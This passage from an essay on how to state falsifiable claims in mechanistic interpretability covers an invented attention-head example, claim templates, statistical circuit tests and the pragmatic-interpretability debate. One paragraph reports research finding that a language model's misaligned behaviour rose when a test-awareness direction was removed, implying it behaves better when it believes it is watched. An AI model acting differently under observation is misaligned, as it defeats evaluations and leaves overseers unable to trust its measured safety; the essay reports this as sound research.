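The researcher can't reasonably blame a failed test on the other two assumptions, the division into heads and the threshold. If the number is spread over several heads, the claim about head 8.3 is wrong. The threshold was the researcher's own choice. To estimate how often the whole procedure rejects true explanations, the researcher could also run it on networks with a planted circuit.

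A failed control for the patch, the metric or the code should void the test, whatever the main result. Otherwise the researcher will investigate the method only after an unwelcome result and accept every welcome one unchecked. Running the controls before the main test removes this temptation.

Even a claim this precise rests on assumptions, so Duhem's argument applies to it as much as to a vague one. The table can't include a problem that nobody has thought of. If one turns up later, the researcher can report the failure, name the suspected assumption and test it separately. Controls strengthen the refutation, as in the earlier calculation, but they don't make it certain.

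### The finished claim about head 8.3

The researcher can now write the whole claim. As before, the head and the numbers are invented.

> In this model, head 8.3 reads whether the subject is singular or plural and writes that information at the last word before the verb, where it affects the choice between "is" and "are". Other heads may do the same. We make this claim only for this model and for sentences like "The keys to the cabinet still" and "Near the cabinet, the keys still". We will patch the head's output at "still" on 400 new pairs for each pattern and each noun. When the subject's number differs, we predict an average effect of at least 20 percent, with at least 80 percent of pairs moving in the predicted direction. When the other noun's number differs, we predict an average effect below 5 percent. If the head follows the nearest noun or the first noun instead, the other noun will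 have the larger effect in one of the two patterns. We will give up the claim if, in either pattern, the 95 percent interval for the subject's effect lies entirely below 20 percent, the interval for the other noun's effect lies entirely above 5 percent, or fewer than 80 percent of pairs move as predicted. If an interval contains its threshold, we will report the test as undecided. We will first run controls for the patch, the metric and the code, and discard the test if one fails. If the subject's effect is too small, we will check for compensation. If we find it, we will withdraw the prediction of 20 percent but not the description of the head's role. We will not blame the threshold or the division into heads.

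This claim is narrower than "head 8.3 is involved in subject-verb agreement" and could easily turn out to be false. It is much longer, but most of it can go in a methods section, as long as the claim in the abstract is no broader.

### Three published templates

Several groups have already published rules for stating claims. *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, from the Mechanistic Validity project, is the strictest about the disconfirmation condition. It requires researchers to publish the condition word for word, with a threshold, and to commit to it before collecting the data. "If the circuit doesn't generalize, we would revisit the claim" fails because it specifies no method, threshold or result. "Not significantly different from baseline" also fails, and rightly, because significance depends partly on sample size.

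The project's own example is the claim that the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small is a primary cause of subject-verb agreement. To test it, the researchers use an optimiser to find a direction in the MLP's activations, then measure how often patching that direction changes the output as predicted, compared with patching a random direction. If the optimised direction's success rate does not exceed the random one's by at least 0.10 in two of three runs, on 200 new prompts, they give up the claim.

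This condition specifies what would count as failure, but a successful test would not establish the whole claim. Another layer could score higher, in which case the MLP would hardly be "primary". A trained direction could also beat a random one by using a dormant pathway, as apparently happened when Makelov and colleagues optimised a direction in an MLP of the same model. A disconfirmation condition therefore also needs a check on whether the claim could be false even if the test succeeds.

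Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-item checklist. Authors state the quantity they measured, the rung of the causal ladder their method reaches, and the rung their claim needs, then compare the two rungs. If the claim needs a higher rung than the method reaches, they can strengthen the method or weaken the wording, for instance from "implements" to "correlates with". They also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying. No item requires them to state a result that would refute the claim. Joshi and colleagues say the checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work or make publication harder.

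Lin and Liu propose that a paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, number its assumptions, and discuss how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed. For each core assumption, authors must also provide a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what finding would count against it. This makes it harder to blame an assumption when a claim fails a test, because the authors have already said what evidence would show the assumption to be false.

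| | Criterion C1 | Joshi and colleagues | Lin and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result that would refute the claim | Required, with a threshold | Not required | Required only for assumptions, as one of three options |
| Commitment before the data | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Rival explanations | Not required | Required | Only where an assumption excludes one |
| List of assumptions | Not required | Not required | Required |
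| Limits of the claim | Not required | Required | Not required |

The three templates therefore complement each other. None requires a control for each assumption or a statement of which control results would void the test.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could fill such sections with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for real assumptions and tests. That may not be enough, because reviewers can't easily tell a considered assumption from a copied one, though they can more easily check a number. Lin and Liu's norm also applies only to causal claims, so authors can avoid it by describing their findings in weaker terms.

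### Hypothesis tests for whole circuits

In 2024, Shi and colleagues tried to replace each author's own standard with statistical tests that anyone could run on any circuit. The IOI circuit failed their three strict tests. Each of these tests starts from a hypothesis that an ideal circuit should satisfy, and rejecting that hypothesis counts against the circuit.

For equivalence, let Δ be the circuit's score on an input minus the full model's score. The hypothesis is that each is about equally likely to do better:

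> |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1

The circuit should therefore beat the model on between 40 and 60 percent of inputs. The IOI circuit beat it on 24 percent, and the other three circuits from trained models beat it on 10 percent or less.

The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining model's scores with the full model's. If the circuit did all the relevant computation, the two sets of scores should be unrelated. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between them, then shuffled one set many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance.

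For minimality, they first had to find out how little an unnecessary connection matters. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times. Let δ(e) be the average change in score from removing a connection e of the original circuit, and δ(r) the change from removing a random added one. The hypothesis for each connection is:

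> P(δ(e) > δ(r)) > 0.9

If the test rejects this for even one connection, after a correction for the number of connections tested, the circuit is not minimal.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from small programs compiled into transformers, so researchers knew these circuits were correct. The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes years.

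| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of x's | Identical by design | Passed | Passed |
| Compiled: reversing a sequence | Identical by design | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Unclear |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text reports a pass, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the connections mattered significantly more than random ones.

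These tests have precise thresholds, but they don't always measure what matters. The equivalence test doesn't account for the size of the difference, so a circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every input fails completely, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest passes.

Passing also means only that the test did not detect a problem, and it is less likely to detect one with little data. A circuit that beats the model on 3 of 10 inputs would pass the equivalence test, but it would fail if it beat the model on 300 of 1,000. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. This may matter for the induction circuit, which passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 passages.

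Under their two more flexible tests, a circuit fails unless the evidence supports it. One checks whether the circuit is closer to the full model than at least 90 percent of random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90 percent of the model's connections, and the other two passed against random circuits with 30 percent. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary, since the comparison shows what an ordinary score is.

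The other flexible test is whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing random connections. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random connections came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the removed values were replaced with values from altered prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

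The results rule out a strict reading of the circuit claims but not a looser one. About 20 percent of the IOI circuit's connections can be removed with little effect, but the circuit is clearly not a random selection of connections. Whether this refutes the original explanation depends on what it claimed, so general tests can't replace stating, for each claim, what result would count against it.

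### Four thresholds set in advance

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a 2026 paper by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, shows what can happen when someone sets thresholds before the analysis. The following account is McCann's own.

McCann trained a small transformer to check sequences of nested brackets and tried to explain the network completely. The explanation had to pass four numerical tests. McCann then applied the same explanation to four more networks, which shared the first network's input and output weights but had different inner weights.

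| Comparison | Threshold | First network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three passed |
| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patches (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablations (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

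The first network seems to pass three of the four tests, but McCann says those passes mean nothing. McCann had planned to write a program by hand, compile it into a transformer and compare that transformer with the trained network. The software for this was unavailable, so McCann used the trained network's own weights and labelled what each part did, which meant the weights matched automatically.

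McCann had also planned to predict the effects of patches with a quick gradient-based estimate. In three of five networks, this estimate was negatively correlated with the measured effects. McCann replaced it with a method that provably gives the same answer as the ablation, so the correlation had to be almost perfect.

The project kept its thresholds but changed what they applied to. A researcher therefore has to fix the whole test in advance, including the method that produces the prediction, and ask whether a false explanation could fail it. The paper calls a change to the training penalty the project's one deviation from the plan, although it also reports both of these replacements and a test with a tenth of the planned samples. Even a careful author can lose track of such changes. Because Mahale registered the analysis of the IOI grid beforehand, readers could at least compare the final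 study with the registered plan.

On the first network, only the comparison of outputs was a real test, and the result was 1.74 times the threshold. McCann calls this a near-miss and keeps the threshold unchanged, but by the rule set in advance it is a small failure. McCann's control, a deliberately damaged version of the network, had a KL divergence nearly 1,000 times higher, so the test can detect at least a gross error.

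The failures on the other networks led McCann to propose that separately trained networks compute the same thing in coordinates that differ by a rotation. This predicts that a single rotation should let a sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstruct another network's activations. With the rotation, the reconstruction was almost as good as on the original network. Without it, the reconstruction was worse at every internal point than guessing the average activation. The result was similar on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters.

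This is a good start by the standards for a sound repair, because the new hypothesis made a prediction that held on other models. But the original claim still failed, since the weights differed by about 280 times the threshold even after a search for the best rotation. McCann credits the fixed thresholds with making such failures impossible to explain away. That seems right, because a correlation of 0.6 could have passed for partial agreement under a looser standard.

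### Judging interpretability by useful results

This work is necessary only if researchers need true explanations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable stand-in for a larger goal, such as making AI systems safe. The team's view, also set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), is that researchers should judge a method by whether it succeeds on a well-chosen task.

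*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that largely supports the change, gives the example of an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and its measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to 8 percent. The reviewer finds the higher rate more believable. If the reviewer is right, the direction was useful even though nobody had a full account of how the model detects a test.

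Unlike many circuit explanations, the pragmatic approach has the advantage that it can clearly fail, because a method may do no better than a simpler one on the task. But such a failure refutes a claim about usefulness and may be little evidence about the mechanism. The test also relies on the auxiliary assumption that the proxy task tracks the real goal. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the team does not explain how a researcher would notice if this stopped being true.

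Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if researchers can rule out rival explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point out that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did well on their training data but failed on a different kind of data.

Suppose someone uses head 8.3 to correct a model's verbs, and tests the method only on sentences in which the subject is the noun nearest the verb. The method would work equally well on these sentences whether the head follows the subject or the nearest noun. But if the head follows the nearest noun, the method would fail on sentences that begin "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is "cabinet".

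The reply is convincing for conclusions that go beyond the cases tested. It doesn't show that researchers always need to know the mechanism, because they can also try the method directly on new kinds of sentences, which often takes less work than finding out what a head does. But they can't do this when the important cases are impossible to test in advance, such as the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. Predictions about those cases have to rest on an account of how the model works, and that account needs to have passed a test that it could have failed.
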